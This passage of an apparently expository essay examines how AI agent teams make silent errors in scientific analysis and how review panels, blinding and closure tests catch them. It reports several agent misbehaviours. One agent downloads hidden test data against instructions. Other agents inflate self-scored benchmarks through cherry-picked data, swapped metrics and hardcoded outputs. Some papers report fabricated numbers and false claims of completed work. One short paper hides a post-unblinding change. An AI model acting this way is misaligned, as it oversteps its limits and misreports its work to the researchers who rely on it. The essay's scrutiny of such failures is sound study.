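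Cui and colleagues avoided this error, but little would look wrong if an agent made it. The luminosity does not enter the fit, so the fit would still converge to the same mass and peak, with the same 437 particles. The uncertainty would shrink in proportion to the result, to about 0.03, so the measurement would look as precise as the correct one. The results in all 39 intervals would be too small by the same factor, so the curve through them would have the right shape. The factor-of-twelve error in Collider-Bench followed the same pattern.

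The error becomes obvious only when the result is compared with an outside value, such as the published 2.54 or a physicist's rough estimate of how many J/psi particles to expect. A new measurement may have no such value. An agent that knows the published answer could also introduce a correction factor of 11.5 to match it, which would hide the error without fixing it.

### Errors that JFC's agents reported but did not fix

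Moreno and colleagues name three errors as the most significant in JFC's analyses. All of them can be silent.

One error is contamination of a background template. A template is the histogram that the statistical model expects from one kind of background, here the Drell–Yan process, in which a quark and an antiquark annihilate to produce a pair of leptons. If events from another process get into the template, the fit scales them up and down together with the Drell–Yan events. The total can still match the data well because the contamination mostly relabels events, but part of the difference may end up in the estimated signal.

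Another is a rank-deficient covariance matrix. A covariance matrix lists the uncertainty of each bin in a histogram and how the bins vary together. It is rank-deficient if it assigns no uncertainty at all to some combination of bins. Take a histogram with two bins whose fractions must add up to 1. If one fraction is too high, the other is too low by the same amount, so with an uncertainty of σ on each, the matrix is

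| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bin 1 | σ² | −σ² |
| Bin 2 | −σ² | σ² |

The covariance matrix has determinant σ⁴ − σ⁴ = 0, so it has no inverse. The usual measure of agreement between data and prediction, χ², requires that inverse. Many programs can substitute an approximate inverse and return a number anyway. Rounding can also leave the determinant slightly different from zero, and χ² may then become enormous for no physical reason.

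The agents also treated correlated uncertainties too simply in the Lund jet plane analysis. As a result, they claimed in the first draft that the data excluded the standard simulation programs "at high significance". They withdrew the claim after automated review.

The third error is a bias in the measured strength of the strong force. Theorists calculate the relevant quantities as a series of successively smaller terms. If a fit uses only the first two terms, the fitted strength shifts to compensate for the missing ones. The curve may still fit well, and the statistical uncertainty does not include the shift.

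The agents mentioned most of these errors in the limitations sections but often did not fix them. Moreno and colleagues consider this "correct diagnosis but deferred treatment" the most characteristic feature of how the agents worked. One example is the top-quark measurement that the agents at first left out of the Higgs fit. Some repairs would have required another analysis of similar size, and JFC has no way to make agents undertake one.

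An error that the agents disclose is not strictly silent, but JFC's target length for a note is 50 to 100 pages, and anyone who takes only the final number will probably miss the warning. The next agent can miss it in the same way.

### How an early error reaches the final result

In a team of agents, each stage builds on the documents from the one before, so a later agent may receive a number without the reasoning behind it. Suppose the agent that inspects the data wrongly records the luminosity as 35.0. The agent that selects the events copies the value, the one that builds the statistical model scales its simulations to it, and the one that writes the note prints it on every figure. A reviewing agent that compares these documents will find them consistent because they all repeat the same mistake.

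Tests can also repeat the mistake. The agent multiplies a chosen cross section by luminosity, acceptance and efficiency to find how many events to add as an artificial signal, then divides by the same three numbers to recover the cross section. The test passes because the wrong luminosity cancels out.

Errors can also spread through JFC's shared log, which records failed approaches so that later agents do not waste time on them. This is sensible if the approach was bad, but if it failed because of a coding mistake, every later agent may avoid the right method.

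In DiscoveryAgent, a system from Stanford and several other institutions, an error spread from one round of work to the next (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026). A director agent assigns literature searches, coding and data analysis to other agents. After each round, the system merges the findings into a written memory and keeps the code for the next round. A scientist can choose the next hypothesis or let the system choose.

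In an autonomous run, the agents had to predict how mutations change protein function. The data for the final test were supposed to stay hidden, but an agent downloaded some of them against its instructions, and later work used predictions stored from that download. The error was hard to see because code that reads a stored file of predictions looks ordinary, and access to the test data tends to raise scores, which gives nobody a reason to look for a fault. A separate agent that audits the records eventually traced the predictions back to the download. Queen and colleagues returned the project to its state after the fifth round, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran all later work. They also excluded a competing system, Kosmos, from the comparison because it had retrieved answers to the same test from the internet.

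An early interpretation can spread in the same way as a file. In another project, an economist used DiscoveryAgent to describe the cost of home insurance in Florida, where the median premium rose from $1,400 in 2018 to $2,200 in 2023. The system repeatedly moved from describing the increase to explaining its cause. Major hurricanes, litigation, insurer insolvencies and the rising cost of insurers' own cover all occurred in this period, and a survey of household expenses cannot separate their effects. The economist corrected the agents between rounds. Otherwise, later rounds could have treated an unsupported cause as established and looked for its consequences.

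### How hard it is to find errors by reading

Queen and colleagues also tested whether people could find errors in an agent's work. They generated a paper from the protein project and inserted errors that misrepresented the code or the records. Four reviewers had up to an hour with the paper and the code. Together they reported 21 problems, only one of which matched an inserted error. Four other reviewers could also question an audit agent with access to the full record of the research. They reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched inserted errors.

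Each group had only four people, and the system's developers ran the test themselves. Some of the problems that did not match may be genuine. Still, a result of one in 21 suggests that having the code does not much help someone who has an hour to read it.

In another experiment, the researchers altered 25 of 50 claims from a project on classifying stars and asked language models to identify the false ones. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims that were flagged. A perfect score is 1. The best model scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records but 0.268 with only the report, so the false claims were hard to recognise from the text alone.

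Access to records did not always help. Kosmos's report said that 58.7% of stars had data in one color filter. The true figure in its records was 44.3%, but the summary only pointed to the file that contained it, and three of six auditors missed the error. Deletions are especially hard to notice because they leave no false sentence to check. All three auditors who had a simpler coding agent's records missed that someone had deleted the report's warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it.

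All the inserted errors contradicted something in the code or records. An error like the wrong luminosity would be harder to find, because the plan, the code, the log and the paper would all contain the same wrong value.

### Errors that a stronger model would not fix

The agent could have found the correct answer in many of these cases. The CMS papers specify where to measure a particle's path from, and a matrix without an inverse is a textbook problem. Stronger models will probably make fewer such mistakes, and models that read plots better should accept fewer bad fits. They may also learn to loosen overly strict selection rules, which led JFC's agents to discard so much signal that several measurements lost sensitivity. But Cui and colleagues used newer models than JFC's and still saw basic mistakes such as confused conventions, even though the agent had the reference papers in a local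 archive.

Other problems arise because necessary information is missing and no model can recover it. CMS had measured the efficiency of its 2010 triggers with real data, but those calibrations are not available in machine-readable form, so Cui and colleagues restricted the proton analysis to one trigger. This excluded about 91% of the published luminosity and made the statistical uncertainties about 3.5 times as large. They also could not evaluate the effect of several simultaneous collisions, or of J/psi particles that come from heavier charm particles.

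A good analyst would report such a gap and estimate how much it might matter. An agent that silently enters zero adds a second error to the one in the archive, and a stronger model might avoid that second error. Cui and colleagues required every effect the agent could not evaluate to be labeled as unevaluated in the tables and captions.

The agents lack some knowledge that physicists have but rarely publish. Moreno and colleagues point out that large collaborations keep their internal reviews private, so language models have probably never seen them. Experienced reviewers know how particular kinds of analysis tend to fail and would notice many of these failures immediately. A stronger model may work out some of them from the physics, but it is less likely to work out that a certain part of a detector behaved oddly for a few weeks in 1994 if only the people who ran it know.

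## How well do agents catch each other's errors?

Reviewing agents catch many mistakes, especially in code, but few researchers have tested them on known errors. Without such a test, it is hard to judge from the problems agents found how many they missed. Moreno and colleagues describe the review panel in JFC in enough detail to show what it should catch, and they report some of the errors it missed.

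### The review panel in JFC

Six kinds of agent review the work in JFC, and an arbiter weighs their findings. The physics reviewer reviews the work as an outsider, without the method documents, so it relies on the model's knowledge of physics. The critical reviewer reads those documents and follows eight required steps. It checks the analysis against the field's conventions, considers what a competing group would have that this analysis lacks, and looks for anything that has got worse since an earlier stage.

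The constructive reviewer suggests further cross-checks or better statistical methods and estimates how much work each would take. The other three have narrower jobs. One runs the 35 programmed checks on the figures and their numbers, another looks up the cited works in databases, and the third inspects the layout of the final PDF.

Reviewers grade each problem they find. An A means a referee would reject the analysis, a B means the problem weakens the analysis, and a C means the problem concerns only style or clarity. The arbiter reads the reviews and the document. If reviewers disagree about how serious a problem is, the arbiter decides and records its reasons. If only one reviewer raised a problem, the arbiter judges whether it is real. The arbiter can also add problems that everyone else missed.

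The arbiter then passes the work, returns it to the executor, or escalates the problem to a person or an earlier stage. If it returns the work, the analysis cannot advance until the executor has dealt with every A finding.

Ten of the programmed checks raise red flags, which automatically count as A findings. Red flags include a negative number of events, a fit that has not converged, and a nonzero prediction with zero uncertainty. Another is raised when the data in a control region, a sample the analysts use to check the background, amount to less than a fifth of the simulated prediction or more than five times as much. The arbiter is not allowed to downgrade a red flag, which is sensible because it is itself a language model and might otherwise accept a plausible excuse.

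These thresholds catch large errors but miss smaller ones. If an agent scaled its simulation with a luminosity 11.5 times too large, a control region would contain about 9% of the predicted events, which would trigger the flag. If the luminosity were too large by a factor of two, the region would contain 50%, which would not. A flag for bad fits also has no effect if the test of the fit is broken, as it was for a time in the Higgs analysis.

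A panel reviews the plan, the statistical model, the result on a tenth of the data and the final note, while the selection of events gets one reviewer and the programmed checks. JFC's one clear disagreement with a published value, the width of the Z boson, came from an imperfect correction for that selection. The full panel had later chances to notice it.

### What the panel caught and what it let through

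The best catch Moreno and colleagues report is an overstated claim about simulation programs in the first Lund jet plane draft. The review traced the error to the treatment of correlated uncertainties, and the final note uses a more cautious comparison. Checking the spelling or rerunning the code would not have found the error, because the code worked and the reasoning was wrong.

Review worked less well in the Higgs analysis, where the uncertainty on the top-quark background was set arbitrarily at 35%. A panel reviewed the statistical model before any real data from the hidden region went into it, and again after the fit to a tenth of the data. A person then approved the unblinding. An agent replaced the guess with the measurement it had already made, but only after this approval. A reviewer may have mentioned the problem earlier and graded it a B, but nobody treated it as a reason to stop.

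JFC's review panel also missed the three errors that Moreno and colleagues consider most significant. They modeled the panel on standard review, which they say exists to catch this kind of issue, yet they conclude that the review rounds "worked as intended at catching mistakes".

That may be true of the mistakes the panel caught, but they give no detection rate. They chose the mix of reviewers and the limit on rounds by rule of thumb, and left comparing different panels for future work. Measuring the rate would require planting known errors, or having physicists search a set of analyses thoroughly, and then counting how many errors the panel flagged. False alarms would have to be counted too, because a panel that objected to everything would catch every error.

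*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Huang and colleagues planted mistakes in agents' responses in other multi-agent systems. Letting agents challenge one another and adding a reviewing agent recovered up to 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents made. This is encouraging, but 96.4% is the best case, and a planted mistake may be easier to spot than one an agent makes because it misunderstands the problem.

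Errors that people made and overlooked are probably a harder test. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) uses 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The papers' authors and human annotators helped confirm the errors. None of the language models tested scored above about 21%. Current models are much stronger, so the score is out of date, but a test of JFC's panel would need this kind of design.

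Verification fails often enough to be one of three categories of failure in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), alongside faulty system design and misalignment between agents. The study drew on more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent frameworks, according to Vijayaraghavan and colleagues. Cemri and colleagues closely read 150 records to identify the 14 kinds of failure in these categories. A team can fail at verification by skipping a check or by reaching the wrong verdict. JFC makes checks hard to skip because no stage can begin until the previous one has passed. It has less protection against wrong verdicts, and at least one check of the Higgs model gave the wrong result.

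### Shared blind spots

The argument for using a panel is that one reviewer will notice what another misses. If three reviewers each catch 70% of errors independently, the share that all three miss is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that all three run on the same model, and that 20% of errors are invisible to it. Each reviewer still catches 70% of errors overall, so it must catch 0.7 / 0.8, or 87.5%, of the visible ones. The share that n such reviewers all miss is

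missed = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125ⁿ

With three reviewers, this is about 20.2%, more than seven times as many as before. These percentages are invented, but they show how quickly extra reviewers stop helping:

| Reviewers | Missed if independent | Missed if 20% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 20.0% |

Testing only one reviewer would not distinguish the two cases, because it catches 70% of errors in both. Testing two reviewers on the same known errors would, because 9% of the errors get past both reviewers if they are independent and 21.3% do if they share the blind spot. Developers could run this test on any panel for which they have a set of known errors.

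The situation may be worse in practice, because the agent that wrote the analysis has usually already corrected the errors it could detect. In the same example, suppose the executor runs on the same model and checks its own work first. It removes all but a tenth of a point in every...

### Do different models notice different errors?

A reviewer with different blind spots would help a good deal. Suppose one of the three reviewers runs on a second model that also misses 20% of errors, half of which are also invisible to the first model. The share of errors that all three miss would then fall from 20.2% to about 11.5%. There is little evidence on how much real models' blind spots overlap.

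The most direct figures come from Naik's test of 78 complex cases, which Vijayaraghavan and colleagues cite. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, rose from 73.1% with one model to 93.9% when two had to agree and 95.6% when three did. The second model helped much more than the third, which is expected if models make some of the same errors. But the questions were multiple-choice, and requiring agreement can raise precision just by excluding difficult cases.

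Another reason to avoid reviewers that share a model with the author is that models reviewing papers favored their own outputs, according to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The survey also reports that agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. Giving an agent the role of a senior physicist may direct its attention to such problems but cannot supply context that the model lacks.

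In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a reviewer from another model family reruns the study from its records, and the original agent then revises the paper. Fujimura reports all five consecutive runs, which avoids the selective reporting found in many demonstrations, and every run produced a paper whose results others can recompute. However, he did not set out to compare this reviewer with one from the same model family, and the AI reviewers that rated the papers at or near workshop level read only the text.

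### What "over 90% error interception" means

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues make a much stronger claim for review by agents. They work at Isotopes AI, whose system has more than 50 agents and analyses financial data for customers. A planner sets out in advance what an acceptable result must contain, other agents write and run the code, and critics can veto the output. The critics run on models from different providers than the agents whose work they check. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report "over 90% internal error interception prior to user exposure", based on 522 customer sessions:

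| What happened | Sessions |
|---|---|
| The work passed the critics at the first attempt | 130 |
| The code critic prompted a successful retry | 337 |
| The chart critic prompted a successful retry | 7 |
| The output critic prompted a successful retry | 7 |
| The user rejected the result | 41 |

All rows except the last add up to 481 sessions (92.1%), but this includes 130 sessions in which the critics intercepted nothing. Of the 392 sessions that needed intervention, 351 (89.5%) ended without a rejection.

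The larger problem is that a session counts as a success if the user did not reject the result, even if the user accepted a plausible wrong number. If a tenth of the 481 accepted results contained such an error, the true success rate would be about 83%, and the data would not show it. The measure can also understate success, because some users rejected correct work over matters of taste such as chart colors. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also do not know how often a critic sent back work that was already correct.

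Most of the successful retries came from the code critic, which looks for syntax errors, misuse of software interfaces and faulty logic. Many syntax errors would have stopped the program anyway. The output critic, which judges whether the finished result meets the user's request, is closer to what a scientific analysis needs. It resolved 7 of the 48 sessions (15%) that earlier checks had left unresolved. The low rate is unsurprising because these were the hard cases.

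Vijayaraghavan and colleagues multiply the failure rates of the layers and get 7.8%, which they say matches the 7.9% of sessions that users rejected. This is no evidence that the layers fail independently. They calculated each rate from the sessions that the previous layer had let through, so the product has to equal the final share apart from rounding:

392/522 × 48/392 × 41/48 = 41/522

The critics did catch some silent errors. In one session, the code that read healthcare invoices ran normally and produced a well-formed table, but the table lacked the invoice numbers. A critic noticed the missing field, and the agents needed four attempts to fill it. This error was easy to recognise because the planner had listed the required contents. A wrong assumption in the plan would be harder to notice.

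Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also ran one test with a known answer, in which the system had to find a $40 discrepancy between nine invoices and an expense report. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, while a single agent succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few trials, this could easily be chance. If the two were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would occur about 14% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The systems also differed in much more than the presence of critics, and the test didn't include a version with critics from the same provider as the writers, so the benefit of mixing providers is still a hypothesis.

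In a further test, when asked to verify its work in five trials where it had found the right answer, the single agent switched to a wrong one in three. This is a warning about self-review, but verification could not have improved any of the answers because all five were already correct.

### Reading the paper or running the code

There is better evidence for giving reviewers more information than for giving them different roles or models. In the experiment by Queen and colleagues, people who could question an agent with access to the full research record found far more planted errors than people who had only the paper and code. Running the code also gives reviewers information they cannot get from reading alone.

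A reviewer who sees only a well-written manuscript has little chance of noticing many of the errors in agents' papers. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents open research problems based on 15 papers and received 135 submissions. In 90 of them, the paper did not match its code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 falsely claimed that the agent had completed some work. Newer models do better. GPT-6 Astra met every integrity requirement on 11 of its 15 submissions, while six of the nine agents had no submission that met them all. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* also names fabricated results as one reason its AI reviewer fell short.

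The largest trial of agents reviewing one another ran on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, from 19 August to 12 November 2026. Thirty-five laboratories chose broad themes and set budgets for 936 agents, which picked their own hypotheses, ran computational experiments and published 936 studies with code and data. The agents exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms. According to Times Higher Education, agents often retracted mistaken claims before publication, and one prominently corrected its own main result.

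Discussion among the agents was not enough to ensure rigor. When review relied on the manuscript alone, agents overlooked errors in the experimental code and often overstated null findings. In the final week, one laboratory started a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. Its reviewers ran the code on the original data and caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed.

Press coverage of the trial emphasised that the agents' work was more rigorous than that of humans. This comparison came from AI judges. As the Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* explains, two of them scored 202 agent papers and comparable human preprints without knowing which were which:

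| Criterion (out of 10) | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigor | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

All eight averages are AI judgments. The rigor scores deserve particular caution because the same trial found that AI reviewers that read only the text miss errors in the code. A model may also prefer prose like its own, even when the authors' identities are hidden.

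Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, reports that when people or agents checked important review comments by rerunning code and comparing the data, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases. The wording doesn't make clear whether this was the paper's conclusion, which would mean about half of the seriously criticised papers were wrong, or the reviewer's, which would mean about half of the serious criticisms were wrong. The checks made a large difference under either reading, but the 156 cases are not a random sample of the 936 studies, so they don't give an overall error rate.

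Agents can also find problems in human work when they recalculate results. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published computational physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of the papers. Not every concern is an error, but the survey also notes that human reviewers detect fewer errors than people commonly assume.

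### Criticism that the agents did not act on

A reviewer can find an error without anyone fixing it. In the NeurIPS experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, another agent and several outside AI tools reviewed the agents' drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* recounts that the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and continued in the same unpromising direction.

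The reviews were also too mild. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that over ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's self-review never recommended acceptance, but it mostly returned a "weak reject" for work that the experts rejected outright. When the outside tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports.

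JFC's arbiter removes some of this freedom, since the executor cannot choose which reviewer to believe and has to deal with every A finding. B findings may still go unresolved. The arbiter is supposed to resolve them before it passes the work, but the summary JFC prepares for the human gate includes a list of remaining B and C findings.

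## Which tests find errors without relying on a model's judgement?

A program can test an analysis without relying on a model's judgement by checking whether its numbers are possible, running it on data with a known answer, scoring it on data the agents never saw, or comparing it with an independent repetition. An agent may still write the test or choose the threshold for passing, so its mistakes can affect the result. Each test also finds only certain kinds of error, so an analysis can pass several of them and still be wrong.

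### Range and consistency checks

The simplest test compares a number with fixed limits. JFC's programmed checks require that the share of events surviving a selection be between 0 and 1, that the event count never rise as the agents add selection rules, and that the shares of the different backgrounds add up to about 100%. Other checks compare numbers that appear in more than one place, such as the count for one process in two plots.

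These checks find impossible values and copying mistakes, but not a wrong value that is possible and appears everywhere, such as the wrong luminosity in the J/psi example.

A consistency check would reveal a discrepancy in the uncertainties reported for the Higgs measurement. The agents' short paper gives a statistical uncertainty of 0.23. In a separate breakdown of the expected uncertainty, Moreno and colleagues give a statistical floor of 0.45, apparently for a larger dataset. More data should reduce this uncertainty, so the two figures are probably different quantities. The discrepancy may be harmless, because analysts separate statistical from systematic uncertainty in several ways, but someone should check.

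Some systems let agents call scientific software only through a fixed form, which rejects missing or impossible inputs. Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out that a valid call can still be scientifically wrong in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*. They suggest that developers attach a machine-readable list of units, conventions and limits of validity to each tool, so that a program can compare the lists whenever one step passes a result to another. This could catch the mix-ups between conventions that Cui and colleagues describe, but particle physics has no such shared system yet.

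### Closure tests

In a closure test, the agents usually split the simulated events in two, build the correction for detector effects from one part, and check whether it recovers the known true values in the other.

In the Lund jet plane analysis, the match was imperfect. χ² per degree of freedom was 2.44, when it should be about 1. The measurement has 57 bins, and with roughly that many degrees of freedom, chance would almost never produce such a value. The average bias was only about 0.4%, and the agents added it to the systematic uncertainty, which was reasonable for a result with a total uncertainty of 4.7%. But JFC's alarm threshold for this test is 3, so a program that reported only "pass" or "fail" would have hidden the bias.

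In a stress test, which is more demanding, the agents distort the simulated truth by a known amount and check whether a correction built from undistorted events recovers the distortion. The test exposes a correction that biases every result towards the simulation.

Neither test can show that the simulation describes the real detector badly, because the correction and the test data come from the same simulation. The agents had only one full ALEPH simulation, so they had to estimate their largest uncertainty, about 3%, indirectly.

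### A signal injection test with numbers

Suppose that analysts expect 400 background events in their signal region and that a signal of the predicted strength, μ = 1, would add 40. They calculate

measured μ = (events counted − estimated background) / 40

They estimate the background from a neighbouring region that they believe contains no signal. In fact, some signal leaks into it and raises the background estimate by 10 events for each unit of μ. When they inject signals of different sizes into simulated data, they get these averages:

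| Injected μ | Events counted | Estimated background | Measured μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 1 | 440 | 410 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 480 | 420 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 560 | 440 | 3 |

The analysis loses a quarter of any signal. The analysts would have missed this if they had tested only μ = 0, with no injected signal, so they need to inject signals of several sizes.

They also need many simulated datasets. At μ = 1, the count in a single dataset varies by about √440, or 21 events, which shifts the measured μ by about 0.5 and would hide the fault. Averaging over 100 datasets reduces this variation to about 0.05, which makes a shortfall of 0.25 obvious. The same datasets show whether the stated uncertainties are realistic. If they are, the injected value should lie within one uncertainty of the measured value in about 68 of the 100.

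Now suppose the analysts fix the leak, but the simulation omits a process that adds 20 real events to the signal region and none to the neighbouring one. Every injection test gives the right answer because the simulated data lack those events too. In the real data, the measured μ is too high by 20/40, or 0.5.

### Data with no effect in them

Analysts can also run the whole analysis on data with any real effect removed, for example by randomly shuffling the "patient" and "healthy" labels in a comparison of the two groups. At the usual 5% threshold, about 5 of 100 shuffled datasets should still give a "significant" difference. If 30 do, the analysis is producing too many false findings, perhaps because the agent tries several comparisons and keeps the best.

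An even simpler version is to supply no data. *Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) reports that a computational biologist gave an empty file to a tool in ClawBio, a library of genetics tools for agents. The tool, which predicts how a person's genes affect their response to drugs, returned "all-normal" results and recommended dosages for 51 drugs. A program that treats a missing variant as a normal one would behave this way. After the developers fixed the tool, Corpas and colleagues tried empty, malformed and content-free files, and it stopped with an error each time.

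A program that never finds anything passes all these tests, so analysts should combine them with injection.

### Agents that scored their own work

If an analysis makes predictions, researchers can withhold part of the data from the agents and have a separate process calculate the score. In a pilot study for *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) instead had agents report their own scores. They gave the agents 12 tasks from five published scientific benchmarks, with the original code and data, and asked them to improve the best published model.

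On five of the 12 tasks, the agents seriously inflated or distorted the evaluation. They reported results on a favorable part of the test data, used information from the test data to choose a model, replaced the official measure with one that suited their model, or wrote the final outputs directly into the code. Zhong and colleagues do not assume bad intent. Many of the original releases had no clear definition of the score or no fixed division of the data, and an agent told to raise a score can exploit either gap.

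The main study used repaired benchmarks, and the agents could see only the training and validation data. A separate agent ran each submitted model on the hidden test data with a standard scoring program, and an auditing agent read the full record of each run. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published results by 10.4% on average, and the auditor flagged no run by any of the four agents tested.

The audit still relies on a model's judgement. Zhong and colleagues checked it by having three other agents audit half of the runs again. They also found that auditors from three model families flagged every known case of cheating from the pilot. Hiding the test data doesn't rely on a model's judgement, because an agent cannot tune its model to data it cannot read. However, the team introduced the repairs, the hidden data and the audit together, so the study cannot show how much each one helped.

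The hidden data behind a held-out score usually come from the same source as the training data, so they share its labelling mistakes and gaps. The score also measures only what its designers chose. The largest improvement, 64.4% on a task about power grids, came partly from training the model on a version of the scoring formula. This is legitimate, and the gain also appeared on unseen data, but the score cannot show whether engineers would find the new model more useful.

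### How JFC hides the data

A measurement usually has no known correct answer to withhold from the agents, but physicists can still withhold the data that decide the result. The plan for a JFC analysis defines these data, and the agents then work in three stages.

At first, they fit only simulated data. The dataset contains exactly the expected number of events in each bin, with or without a signal, so the fit should return what they put in. Their plots leave out the real data in the hidden region or replace it with simulated data. This stage can expose a fit that is unstable or cannot recover a signal, and it shows how precise the measurement is likely to be.

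The agents next fit a random 10% of the hidden data. JFC fixes the random seed, so the same events are selected each time. The agents look for gross disagreement with the simulation, a fit that does not converge, or a systematic effect that the fit shifts much further than expected. The statistical uncertainty is about three times as large as with the full data, so the sample reveals little about the final answer.

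It also reveals little about rare events. The full Higgs sample contains 27,240 events, but only 71 are in the category richest in signal. A tenth of that category is about seven events, so a serious fault there could easily go unnoticed.

After a person approves, the agents fit all the data and compare the results with those from both earlier stages. Agreement with the 10% sample is partly automatic because those events are also in the full dataset.

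Blinding prevents people and agents from steering the result, but it does not find mistakes such as a wrong luminosity. The blinding rule in JFC is also an instruction to the agents, which must "never access signal region data" without approval. An agent in DiscoveryAgent downloaded hidden test data against its instructions, so keeping the signal region files where agents cannot open them would be safer.

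### The Higgs result that changed after unblinding

Late in the analysis, the agents replaced a guessed 35% uncertainty on the top-quark background with a measurement, which changed the Higgs signal strength from 0.34 ± 1.20 to 1.20 ± 1.13.

There is a good case for the change. Top quarks nearly always produce bottom quarks, so the agents had excluded events with an identified bottom-quark jet from the Higgs sample. They used the excluded events to measure the top-quark background in three control regions. The simulation predicted too many events in all three. Multiplying the prediction by a common factor of 0.653 ± 0.078 brought it into agreement with the data, and the factor's 12% uncertainty is much smaller than the original 35%. An expert would probably have asked for the same change whatever the first result was.

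The change still needs separate scrutiny, because the agents made it after seeing a low value and might not have looked for a fault if the first fit had given 1.20. One thing to check is the size of the shift. When analysts fit the same data twice and use more precise information the second time, the result typically moves by about

√(first uncertainty² − second uncertainty²) = √(1.20² − 1.13²) ≈ 0.40

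It actually moved by 0.86, about twice as far. If both fits were sound, a shift at least this large would happen about once in 30 cases. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes bell-shaped uncertainties and no other changes to the fit. A reviewer should at least ask whether anything else changed.

The factor of 0.653 also needs an explanation. If the simulation produces too many top quarks, reducing this background everywhere is correct. But suppose the detector identifies fewer bottom-quark jets than the simulation assumes. The control regions would then contain fewer top-quark events than simulated, and the Higgs sample, which excludes events with identified bottom-quark jets, would contain more. Scaling down the background in both places would make the Higgs signal look too large. The fit allows for this by letting the efficiency for identifying bottom-quark jets vary in both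 samples together, which helps only if the allowed range is wide enough.

Someone who has not seen the result could review such a change using only the control regions and the simulated data. The analysts should also report both values. Moreno and colleagues do this in their own text, but the agents' short paper gives only 1.20 and describes the top-quark measurement as if it had been in the fit from the start.

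### A test that every fit passed

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the statistical model describes the data. It gives a p-value, which here is the probability that a correct model would fit at least as badly as this one. A very small p-value suggests that the model is wrong.

The faulty test that JFC's agents wrote for the Higgs analysis gave every fit a p-value of about 0.99, which made the fits look nearly perfect. With the standard test that replaced it, the main fit still passed, but its p-value was 0.065, just above the customary limit of 0.05. A rebuild of the model in separate software confirmed this value.

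The p-values of 0.99 were a warning. If a model is correct, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.99 or more should occur about once in 100 fits, and three unrelated fits should all reach it about once in a million attempts. But this test never failed, and people tend to check a test when it fails.

The agents could have checked the test in two ways before using it. They could have generated many datasets from the model and checked that the p-values were evenly spread. They could also have made the model wrong on purpose, for example by removing one of the main backgrounds, and checked that the p-value fell sharply. A test that gives every fit a p-value of 0.99 fails both checks. Deliberate errors can be used to test other checks too. A programmer can insert a negative event count to see whether the range check reports it, or let some signal leak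 into the background estimate to see whether the injection test fails.

### Writing the analysis again

In an independent reimplementation, someone writes a second version of the analysis without copying the first. If the results disagree, at least one version contains an error or the written method is ambiguous.

A reimplementation tests only the steps that come after its starting point. The rebuild of the Higgs model in CMS software started from the original's event counts, so it tested only the fitting program. A rebuild from the raw collision data and the written method would also test the event selection and the background estimates. Moreno and colleagues suggest that collaborations could require an independent reimplementation of key results when agents have done much of the work.

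Zhong and colleagues accepted a benchmark only after reproducing its main published result. This test revealed gaps in published work. For three of the 20 benchmarks, they had to add a training program that the original release lacked.

Reimplementing an analysis can fail to reveal an error in its method, because two programs that follow the same wrong plan will produce matching results. Two agents that run on the same model may also misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

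### Running the analysis many times

If researchers give several agents the same question and data but no detailed plan, they can see how much the answer depends on the agents' choices. JFC provides a first hint of this dependence. Moreno and colleagues ran the Higgs prompt with Claude Opus 4.8, an agent based on GPT-5.5, and Claude Fable 5. Opus and GPT-5.5 gave values near or somewhat above the prediction, while Fable 5 gave a negative value.

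All three values are compatible within their uncertainties, but this is a weak test. The runs used the same collisions, so they shared most of the chance fluctuations in the data and should agree much more closely than results from separate datasets would. Most of the difference between the values probably comes from the analysis. With one run per model, it is impossible to tell whether the models differ or whether three runs of Opus would have varied just as much.

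*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on one data analysis task and found that output differed even between runs of the same model with identical settings. The models wrote their code in a single attempt, so the result may not apply to agents that can run and revise their code.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents each tested six hypotheses about market quality on the same trading data for a large US stock fund. They disagreed about as much as human teams do. Most of the spread came from a few choices of method, and for some hypotheses a single choice explained nearly all of it. Agents that made the same choice got similar results, so a researcher can examine one decision closely instead of reading 150 reports.

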